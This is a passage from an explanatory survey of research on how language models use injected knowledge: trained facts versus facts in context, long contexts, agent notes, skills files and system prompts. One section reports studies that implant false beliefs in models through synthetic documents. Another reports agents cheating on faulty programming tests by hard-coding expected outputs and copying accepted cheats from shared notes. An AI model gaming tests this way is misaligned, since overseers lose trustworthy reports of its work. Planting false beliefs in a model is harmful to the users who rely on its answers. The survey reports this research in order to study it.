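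The clearest result came from an older set of fictional celebrities by Berglund and colleagues. Suppose the model trains on the statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each word more probable given the words before it. If N is the name and D the description, then for this sentence it raises

log p(N) + log p(D | N)

The test gives the description and asks for the name, so it depends on p(N | D). Bayes' rule connects the two:

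p(N | D) = p(D | N) p(N) / p(D)

If the network's probabilities were consistent with each other, learning the sentence in one direction would therefore teach it the other. But the network computes p(N | D) afresh from its weights when it reads the description, and training on this sentence never required that calculation. The training data did include sentences with the description first for some other celebrities, and from those the network learned to follow a description with one of those celebrities' names. When the fine-tuned model had to choose between Barrington and three wrong names, it preferred the names it had seen after descriptions in training, whatever the description was. Its accuracy was close to zero, compared with 25% for guessing. When the model had the whole dataset in its context instead, it got nearly all the reversals right.

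The gap was smaller on the other sets. Placing the facts in context worked modestly better than fine-tuning on the nonsense comparisons and much better on the syllogisms, where fine-tuning still beat chance. It worked moderately better on the encyclopedia, where fine-tuning also produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues think related facts helped, because a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has another reason to associate eagles with birds. Neither method did well when the articles mentioned a category only once, to name its parent category.

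The advantage of context also depends on the model and the material. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in context than after fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the larger model much less accurate with the facts in context. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context, because longer contexts caused interference. They also tried teaching a procedure, a made-up set of rules for transforming formulas. Context worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but adding more barely improved results in context, while fine-tuning kept improving.

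### Writing the inferences into the training data

If a model can draw an inference from text in its context, that inference can be generated before training and used as training data. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, a language model rephrases and reverses one sentence at a time. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", it might write "glon are less dangerous than femp", and fine-tuning on that sentence teaches the reversed comparison. In the second, the model receives the whole training set and one target document, and writes what follows from combining them.

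Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset did about as well as putting the facts in the context on the celebrity reversals, and better on many of the encyclopedia tests. The additions contain only what the original facts already implied, so inferences are drawn when the data is prepared instead of when the question is asked.

The drawback is that someone has to add inferences for every set of facts. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on two invented encyclopedias but added inferences for only one. The model did no better on the other than it did after plain fine-tuning. They suspect that some of the earlier gain on reversals came from added sentences that duplicated the test questions.

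Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning its way to correct answers worked better. This carried over to the second encyclopedia, and on syllogisms the model did about as well as it did with all the documents in context. It had learned to write down relevant facts from memory before answering, which put them in its context, where it could combine them.

Pure reversals remained hard. When asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model guessed names and checked each one, recalling, for example, that one was an architect and another raced hoverboards. Each check goes from name to description, the direction the model was trained on, so it needs no reversal. But this works only if the right name is among the guesses, and the model often checked badly. Its accuracy on a single attempt was low, and well below its accuracy with the dataset in context.

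### How firmly a model holds a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used behaviour and activations to measure how far a model treats an implanted fact like something it learned in its original training, which they call belief depth. In their main experiments, they tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others contradicted basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

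The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, a Claude model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for a fact, and they kept the most effective. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which rewrites individual associations in the network, such as the one between baking a cake and 350°F. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Generating the documents costs about $80 per fact.

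The first tests checked whether models used the facts they had been given. A model given the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F should apply it when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Prompting and document training passed these tests on most facts, though both struggled with the most absurd ones in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed the tests.

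The researchers then challenged the models by telling them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense, asking them to find errors in a text that supported the false fact, or having another model argue against them for four turns. One false fact was that Kansas voters passed an anti-abortion amendment in August 2022 by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. When told to answer from common sense, the prompted model replied that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model repeated the false result, including the margin. False facts instilled by document training generally survived these challenges, except for the most absurd ones. Longer reasoning also did little to weaken them. In a test with Qwen3-32B, the model switched between the false and true claims partway through its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

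The third group of tests used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Standard probes, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, after both prompting and document training. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes specifically to separate the true from the false. These probes caught most of the false facts. The exceptions were all the document-trained facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events just before. Detecting these facts does not prove that the model disbelieved them, since the invented documents used words of surprise unusually often and the probes may have picked up on that.

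Warnings in a document also have less effect when a model is trained on the document than when it reads it in context. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. When asked, the model easily recognised such documents as untrustworthy. But training on them implanted plausible facts almost as well as training on documents without the notice, and the notice weakened only the most absurd facts.

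Document training also has limits. In its simplest form, it made models bring up the implanted fact where it was irrelevant, such as mentioning a particular drug when asked about careers in health policy. Mixing in web text and marking the documents with a special prefix reduced this. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's answers to direct questions on those subjects but not its behaviour in related tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that document training did not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat for reward.

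### Whether the two studies disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that models do more with facts in context than with facts trained into the weights, while Slocum and colleagues found that prompting fails to implant facts deeply and training often succeeds. Part of the difference is in the training data. Slocum and colleagues' 40,000 documents spell out a fact's consequences in many settings, so they resemble the enlarged datasets in Lampinen and colleagues' remedy more than their plain fine-tuning data. When Slocum and colleagues trained instead on the same number of paraphrases of a single description, the model answered direct questions about as well but used the fact less in reasoning only distantly related to it, which fits Lampinen and colleagues' results.

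The rest of the difference comes from what the studies tested. They largely agree on how well models use a fact, because prompting did well in both. In Slocum and colleagues' study, prompting fell behind when someone challenged the fact, which Lampinen and colleagues never tested. The facts also differed in whether they conflicted with the model's earlier training. Nothing in Gemini's weights contradicts a statement about femp, whereas Llama's training data probably indicated that the Kansas amendment failed.

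The challenges are also a harder test for a prompted fact than for a trained one, because the prompted fact and the demand to answer from common sense are both text in the same context. A model that drops the fact may just be following that demand. This would be a failure of belief, but many developers would want the model to behave this way.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) test this more directly in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, because they measured both properties on the same facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B once on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag, so that the model would accept any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if it agreed with the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts absent from training, the belief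 rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

For most kinds of fact, the new model used a tagged fact in distantly related reasoning nearly as often as a model trained only on documents about that fact. But it abandoned the fact more often when a user insisted twice that it was wrong.

The original model's score of 0.09 also understates how often it went along with tagged facts. When it did, it nearly always mentioned where the fact came from, which the scoring treats as failure. For most purposes this is not a fault. A robot that stays out of the nursery because "the family said so" still does what the family wants. Similarly, when Sutradhar and Roger tried to use their method to change how models behave in safety tests, the tag did not clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt, because these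 small models often acted on such text anyway.

Firmness matters more if other people can talk to the agent, or if it reads material that its owner does not control. For example, a visitor who tells the robot that the baby is at her grandmother's perhaps should not be able to cancel the rule.

### When the context contradicts the weights

A model that holds on to an implanted fact during an argument can still abandon it after reading a document. Slocum and colleagues placed their document-trained models in a simulated agent with a web search tool, which returned a detailed account of the truth. The models' belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. The researchers then gave the original model search results that supported the false facts, and on most kinds of fact its belief shifted towards the falsehood by about as much. Authoritative text seems to sway the models whether it is true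 or false. Of the formats tested for presenting the same account, search results had the strongest effect and system prompts the weakest.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) brings together measurements of how often models follow the context when it contradicts their training. In one earlier experiment, they did so 96% of the time when the passage was fluent and coherent. Passages made by simply swapping one name for another are less convincing because they often make no sense. In the paper's own tests, four of the five models followed the context in at least 94% of cases, regardless of how certain they were of the trained answer.

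These figures seem to conflict with the finding that prompted facts collapse under challenge. A likely explanation is that the figures come from situations where the context contains a single source and nothing leads the model to draw on its own knowledge. An instruction to answer from common sense does lead it to draw on that knowledge, and the model may then give the answer it learned in training instead of the one in the context.

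Adding text to the context can also change answers to unrelated questions. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study of six models in which placing a passage before a question stopped the models from giving a correct answer learned in training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. For example, a model that can normally name a film's director may fail to do so after a paragraph on medieval poetry. An injection should leave other behaviour intact, so this is a serious side effect, although it may be weaker in newer models.

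Researchers have looked for the parts of the network that settle these conflicts, hoping to control the outcome. Some attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, appeared to push the model's answer towards the context, and others towards the trained memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reviews work reporting that the same head can do either when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting one head is not a dependable fix.

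The context can also contain conflicting facts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on conflicting evidence and found that they consistently favoured whatever came first. If the family moves the baby's nap to the morning and types the new hours below the old ones, the model may still use the old hours. It would be safer to delete them.

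### Facts in a long context

A model also has to find a fact in the context among everything else there. Early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it in nearly the same words, so a model could find it by matching words. NoLiMa, a benchmark from 2025, removes the shared words. In an example given in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

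*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on a more conventional question-answering task. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.

| Task and model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
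| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| Question answering, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Question answering, Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

Results look much better on the conventional task. Using an injected rule is often more like NoLiMa, since the model has to apply a rule about "the nursery" when the robot's log mentions only a cot and a night light. The paper's proposed method changes how the network represents the position of words, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how the model handles position, rather than from missing knowledge of where the opera house is.

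The performance of larger and newer models also declines as the input grows, though generally at greater lengths. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks that require tracking changing facts and learning patterns from the text. Performance fell significantly as the input grew from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made the least use of evidence near the middle of the context.

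The decline can be sudden. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured 11 models at three lengths and found an average loss of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. GLM 4.7 had lost only about 3 points at 128,000 tokens but 29 at 200,000, so a test at moderate length would not have predicted the larger loss.

This favours retrieval over pasting in a whole manual, because a search program can pick out the few relevant passages and keep the context short. The language model can do the search itself only when the collection is small. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gemini-3-flash had to identify which documents in its context were relevant to a query. Its first choice was right 95% of the time with 500 documents and 16.2% with 10,000.

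A model can find the right passage and still fail to apply it. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests separately whether a model can retrieve information from far back in its context and whether that information changes how it interprets a later phrase. Near the maximum length that each system could handle, the systems retrieved the information every time in all four sets of runs, but interpreted the phrase correctly only 86 to 94% of the time. In the remaining cases, they presumably used the phrase's usual meaning instead of the one set by the context. Asking the robot to repeat the nursery rule is therefore a weak check on whether it will follow the rule.

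## Language-model agents that work from manuals and written notes

Researchers usually test whether a model can use facts in its context by asking it questions. An agent's task is harder because it must use what it reads to choose hundreds of actions in a row, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning finds such actions by trial and error, often over millions of steps. In 2023, a group of researchers tried to replace all of that trial and error with one document.

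### Playing a game from its research paper

In *SPRING*, Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play Crafter, a simple survival game inspired by Minecraft, using the text of the academic paper that introduced the game. The player explores a randomly generated grid world, needs food, water and rest, and can unlock 22 achievements using 17 actions. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, the player needs a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and a wooden pickaxe to mine stone.

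The paper was too long for most language models of the time, so a model first selected the paragraphs it judged either to help a player succeed or to describe the game's mechanics or strategies. It then answered four questions about each selected paragraph, such as what the actions are and what each one requires, and merged the answers into a short manual, C, which stayed in the context for the whole game.

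An image-matching program turned each screen into a description for GPT-4, which did not see the screen. The description listed the nearest object of each kind, its distance and direction, and the player's health and inventory.

At each step, the model answered nine fixed questions about what was nearby, whether the last action had worked, which tasks came first and which actions were possible. Wu and colleagues arranged the questions in a graph, with an arrow from u to q if answering q requires the answer to u. The model M answered question q at step t as follows:

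A_q(t) = M(C, d(t−1), d(t), {A_u(t) : u → q}, q)

For each question, the model received the manual, the last two descriptions and only the answers to the questions directly before it in the graph. One question asked for the five best actions, a later one asked whether the requirements for each were met, and the last asked for the best action the player could carry out. A program searched the final answer for the name of one of the 17 actions and sent that action to the game.

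The table compares the result with agents that trained on the game.

| Player | Score | Reward per game | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 | not applicable |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 27.3% | 12.3 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5% | 11.7 | 1 million |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0% | 9.0 | 1 million |
| ELLM | not reported | 6.0 | 5 million |
| PPO | 4.6% | 4.2 | 1 million |
| Random actions | 1.6% | 2.1 | 0 |

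The reward is one point per achievement, plus or minus a tenth of a point for each health point gained or lost. On this measure SPRING and DreamerV3 were about equal, since the margins were 0.7 and 1.9 and SPRING played only five games. The score is

S = exp[(1/22) Σ ln(1 + s_i)] − 1

where s_i is the percentage of games in which the player unlocks achievement i. Because of the logarithm, going from 0 to 1% on one achievement counts for about as much as going from 50 to 100% on another. SPRING's lead is much larger here because it sometimes reached achievements that the trained agents almost never found, such as making a stone pickaxe.

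The benchmark limits agents to one million steps, but an agent can learn much more with further practice. *ZeroHero* (2026) trained small agents on expert demonstrations and then through play. After a billion decisions, its agent averaged 19.19 of the 22 achievements, while SPRING's reward corresponds to roughly 12 or 13 achievements. Reading the paper therefore saved a great deal of practice, but a very large amount of practice can still produce a better agent.

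### How much of this came from the text

Without the manual, the same system earned a reward of 0.5, which is worse than acting at random. Wu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 never having encountered Crafter, because its training data ended in September 2021. But in *Mars* (2024), GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules. It may have learned some of the answers from text about Minecraft, or worked them out from common sense.

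The reward may also have been very low because the manual contained the list of actions, and one of the nine questions required the model to choose only from that list. Without the list, many answers probably didn't name a valid action. A fairer comparison is with a version that had only the list of actions and their requirements, which received a reward of 8.2. Adding the rest of the paper's advice raised this to 12.3.

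Wu and colleagues also deleted the two lines stating that a wooden pickaxe requires a nearby table. The reward fell to 9.4 because eleven later achievements depend on that pickaxe. But the agent eventually recovered when, after several failed attempts, it guessed that it needed a table. In Syed's gridworld, by contrast, a missing fact could make the action mask forbid a necessary action, and the agent could not override the mask. Text instructions leave every action available, so an agent can find out that they are incomplete.

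But an agent may not look for things that the text leaves out. SPRING never placed a stone on the ground because the paper it worked from did not describe this as useful, although agents easily reach this achievement by random exploration. *SmartPlay* (2023) points out that the manual also left out some quantities, such as the eight stones needed for a furnace. True statements about the ordinary game can also mislead an agent when the rules change. *Mars* includes versions of Crafter whose rules defy common sense, and in some of them GPT-4 did worse when its context contained the normal rules.

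Having the right text in context was not enough either. When GPT-4 had the full manual but was asked only to name an action, it earned 2.4, about the same as random play. When it was given all nine questions in a plain list, it earned 4.3. It might note early on that it needed a pickaxe to mine the stone ahead, then ignore this when choosing an action. The graph helped by leaving most of the earlier answers out of each prompt.

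The method also depended heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 earned a reward of only 3.3 with the same manual and graph. *AgentKit* (2024) reports that SPRING did worse with GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4. *AgentKit* added reflection and learning during play, which brought the reward back to about the original level at 45% lower cost. The original SPRING agent made nine queries per step and cost up to $270 per game.

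### Game-playing models in 2026

Current models need far less of this support. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed Portal, a puzzle game in which the player moves through linked openings in walls and floors. It worked from the screen, planned its own moves and had no human help, according to Benchmark.pl's *GPT 6 nauczyło się grać w Portala* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run took 24 hours and used $571 worth of tokens.

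Portal came out in 2007 and many walkthroughs are online, so the model's training data probably included solutions. The model's success is impressive, but it is weak evidence that a model can learn a game that wasn't in its training data.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tests this more directly. Models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, normally ten times per run. The system compacts the context when it gets too long, and Epoch AI encourages the models to take notes, which are their only way to keep specific information after that. As of July 2026, there was little evidence that they improved with practice. So a model that can use somebody else's manual may still be poor at writing a useful one for itself.

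### Notes written from experience

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a more structured way of taking notes. ACE divides the work between three roles, and the main experiments use the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for all three.

The *generator* attempts a task using the current notes. Suppose it has to find every unpaid invoice in an email account. It requests the messages, gets only the first page of results and misses two invoices. The *reflector* reads the record of the attempt, along with any error messages or correct answers, and works out what went wrong. The lesson here is that the email program returns results in pages, so the agent must keep requesting pages until none are left. The *curator* turns this lesson into a short entry for the notes.

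Each entry has an ID and two counters, which record how often the generator marked it as helpful or harmful. An ordinary program, not a language model, adds new entries, updates existing ones, and removes those that mean nearly the same thing as others. The agent can go through the training tasks several times, and the notes improve with each pass. The model's weights never change, so this is injection, although the knowledge comes from the agent's own experience instead of from a person.

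The table shows results on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email, and on two tests of financial analysis. "Answers" means the reflector could see the correct answers. The first group took notes on separate training tasks, and the second took notes during the test, after each attempt.

| Method | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| Training tasks: examples in the context, with answers | 46.0 | 69.6 |
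| Training tasks: GEPA, with answers | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| Training tasks: ACE, with answers | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| Training tasks: ACE, without answers | 57.2 | 77.1 |
| During the test: Dynamic Cheatsheet, without answers | 51.9 | 65.4 |
| During the test: ACE, without answers | 59.5 | 72.9 |

GEPA repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that perform well. Dynamic Cheatsheet keeps notes and has a language model rewrite all of them after each task.

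When a model rewrites all of its notes at once, it can lose most of what they contained. Zhang and colleagues call this *context collapse*. In one AppWorld run with Dynamic Cheatsheet, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

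ACE avoids this problem because no language model ever rewrites the whole file. Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE with full rewrites on the easier half of AppWorld. The average rose from 53.3 without notes to only 56.9, compared with 70.3 when ACE added entries one at a time. The generator, reflector and tasks were the same, so most of the benefit came from the way the notes were stored.

Zhang and colleagues did not train the model's weights on these tasks for comparison. They cite earlier work in which GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, with up to 10 to 20% higher accuracy and as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts. ACE then beat GEPA on AppWorld. Together, these results suggest that notes can compete with training when practice is limited, though the two comparisons used different tasks. *ZeroHero*'s result on Crafter suggests that training may do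 much better when practice is plentiful.

Notes also have a running cost that training doesn't, because the model has to read them again each time. On AppWorld, ACE increased the input per task from about 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. However, providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this reduced the input bill by 82.6%.

### How an agent can tell which notes are right

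On AppWorld, ACE worked nearly as well without the correct answers because the agent's code either runs or produces an error. Financial analysis does not always provide such a signal. In one of the two tests, the model assigns numbers in company reports to one of 139 categories, and a wrong choice produces no error. Taking notes with ACE during this test lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3% when ACE could not see the answers, but raised it to 76.7% when it could. Without the answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet also lowered accuracy, to 68.3%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller open model, it lowered accuracy much more, from 66.6 to 55.8%.

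A few bad notes do little damage. Zhang and colleagues had the reflector produce harmful lessons at regular intervals during training on the same test. With a harmful lesson at every tenth step, accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 78.3% with none. Accuracy fell below that of a model without notes only when every lesson was harmful, in which case it was 66.7%. Random mistakes may therefore matter less than a signal that is always missing or wrong.

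Agents do even worse when they write instructions before trying the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested *skills*, which are folders containing written instructions and sometimes scripts or examples. An agent sees a short description of each skill and can open the ones it needs. In one condition, people had written or collected the skills. In another, one session of the agent wrote skills for a task without solving it, and a fresh session then used them.

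| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three agents worse, partly for reasons unrelated to the skills' content. Li and colleagues examined some of the runs and found that Codex and Gemini CLI usually did not open the skills. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes left too little room to finish the task.

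But some skills were confidently wrong. For a task about calculating the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both later runs used the script without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill had warned against exactly this assumption. (The benchmark's makers later changed the grading to accept millimetres as well, so the example is less damning than it looks.)

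An earlier version of the benchmark, summarised in *SoK* (2026), found an average loss of only 1.3 percentage points from self-written skills. Neither version found a benefit, but the size of the loss is uncertain because the tasks and agents changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that even some tasks kept across versions now have different instructions or environments.

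This is consistent with ACE's success, because the agents in *SkillsBench* had to predict what would be useful, whereas ACE's notes come from attempts that had already succeeded or failed. If the vacuuming robot wrote its own cleaning manual before entering the house, the manual would contain only its existing assumptions about houses.

### When human-written files help

In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills raised the average success rate across 18 combinations of model and agent software from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain was largest in natural science (28.8 points) and smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think models benefit most from procedures that were rare in their training data. On one task about detecting network intrusions, the skill raised the success rate from 0% to 81.5%.

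These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The results therefore show how much skills can help on suitable tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

Coding agents are a good test of what happens without that selection. More than 60,000 public software projects now include a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads at the start of every task. The file usually describes the project and explains how to run its tests and which tools to use. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features.

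The study used 300 existing tasks from popular projects and 138 new ones from 12 less-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Four agents attempted each task both without a file and with one that a language model had written. On the new tasks, the agents also made attempts with the developers' file.

Model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The cost went up in every case, and the table shows the average per task on the 138 new tasks.

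| Agent | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| Codex with GPT-5.1 mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

On average, model-written files raised costs by 23% here and by 20% on the popular projects.

The files changed the agents' behaviour quite reliably. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file did not mention it. The agents also ran more tests and read more of the project, but this extra work seldom changed whether they succeeded.

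Project overviews were particularly unhelpful. Agents with one took about as many steps to find the relevant files as agents without one. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, partly because it searched for the context file and reread it, sometimes more than once, even though the text was already in its context.

The files can still be worth keeping. A developer may want an agent to use uv because everyone else on the project does, and the tests did not check for that. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping only instructions that the agent could not find elsewhere in the project. By that standard, a file would include specific commands but usually not a description of the folders, which the agent can look at itself.

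*SkillsBench* found something similar about length. Tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19.0 and 21.5 percentage points, while those with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. The last group had just five tasks, which may have differed in other ways. Tasks with four or more skills also gained less than those with one to three. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills made the average result slightly worse. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, the skill often prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked.

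Zhang and colleagues argue the opposite, that language models do better with long, detailed notes and can pick out what matters. Their results support this for AppWorld, where the details are about particular apps and come from attempts at the tasks. They also concede that some tasks need only one rule. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the length vary and produces 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task. The right length seems to depend on how much the agent needs to know that it can't easily find out for itself. Each added page also makes the important facts harder for the model to find.

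Skills have an advantage here because the agent opens them only when their descriptions seem relevant, whereas it reads AGENTS.md every time. However, the nursery rule would be a poor candidate for a skill, because a robot that didn't realise the rule was relevant would never open the skill.

### Cheating that spreads through shared notes

Agents can also learn bad behaviour from what they read. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. For example, the test might expect 7 when the correct answer is 6, so correct code fails it. An agent can pass by writing code that returns 7 for that input, but its instructions explicitly forbid treating test inputs differently. If it cannot complete the task, it is supposed to stop and explain.

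When agents based on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because of the faulty test, it accepted cheats and rejected correct solutions.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the file contained. With none, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, as did 9% of GPT-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 86% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even with an accepted cheat in view.

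In the first round, when the file was empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out. The sentence was accurate and did not encourage cheating, but it revealed how the agents' code would be judged.

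Many agents still cheated after seeing that an earlier cheat had been rejected. When the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalised, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid also replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer caught all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw those cheats still cheated.

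There are two likely reasons, and both may apply. An "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed, and agents often mentioned the label in their written reasoning. The file also contains working code that shows how to pass a test every honest solution fails. A "rejected" label removes the apparent permission but leaves the method in the context. Having no honest way to pass is unusual, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

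Warnings from honest teammates helped more, if they came in time. When the file had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, after a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it had already been accepted. Where the warning appeared also mattered. A note in the file itself, placed above an honest agent's code and explaining why that agent had stopped, made almost no difference.

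When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over through the notes. More might carry over if the notes include ready-made code, as ACE's do.

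Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, because agents cannot write special cases for tests they cannot see. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might also help, since agents could no longer copy them, but no experiment has tested this.

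## System prompts and stated facts in deployed models

A system prompt can reach every user of a product at once, because the company puts the same text at the start of each conversation, whereas a shared file of notes reaches one team of agents. It is also the quickest way to change a product, so OpenAI used it to try to reduce flattery in GPT-4o and talk of goblins in Codex before it could change the models' training.

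### Why a model follows its system prompt

A language model keeps no memory between calls. Each time a user sends a message, the provider's software joins the system prompt s, the conversation so far h and the new message u into one long sequence, with markers that show where each part begins and who wrote it. The model then produces its answer y one token at a time, with probabilities

π(y_i | s, h, u, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

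This formula does not rank s above u. The same weights process both, and the markers are also tokens. If the model treats the system prompt as an order and the rest as requests, it learned to do so in training.

A model that has only learned to predict web text may treat a rule as a document to continue. Given "Do not vacuum the nursery", it might add a second rule about the kitchen. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) traces the shift to following instructions to two fine-tuning projects. In the first, researchers trained FLAN on more than 60 tasks, each described by a plain-language instruction. FLAN then beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 tasks of kinds it hadn't trained on. In the second, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples written by people, then on people's ratings of its answers. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the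 original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

A system prompt does not change a model's weights, but it relies on earlier training that did. That training may be uneven, so a model can be reliable with the kinds of instruction it was trained on but much less reliable with others.

### The order of authority

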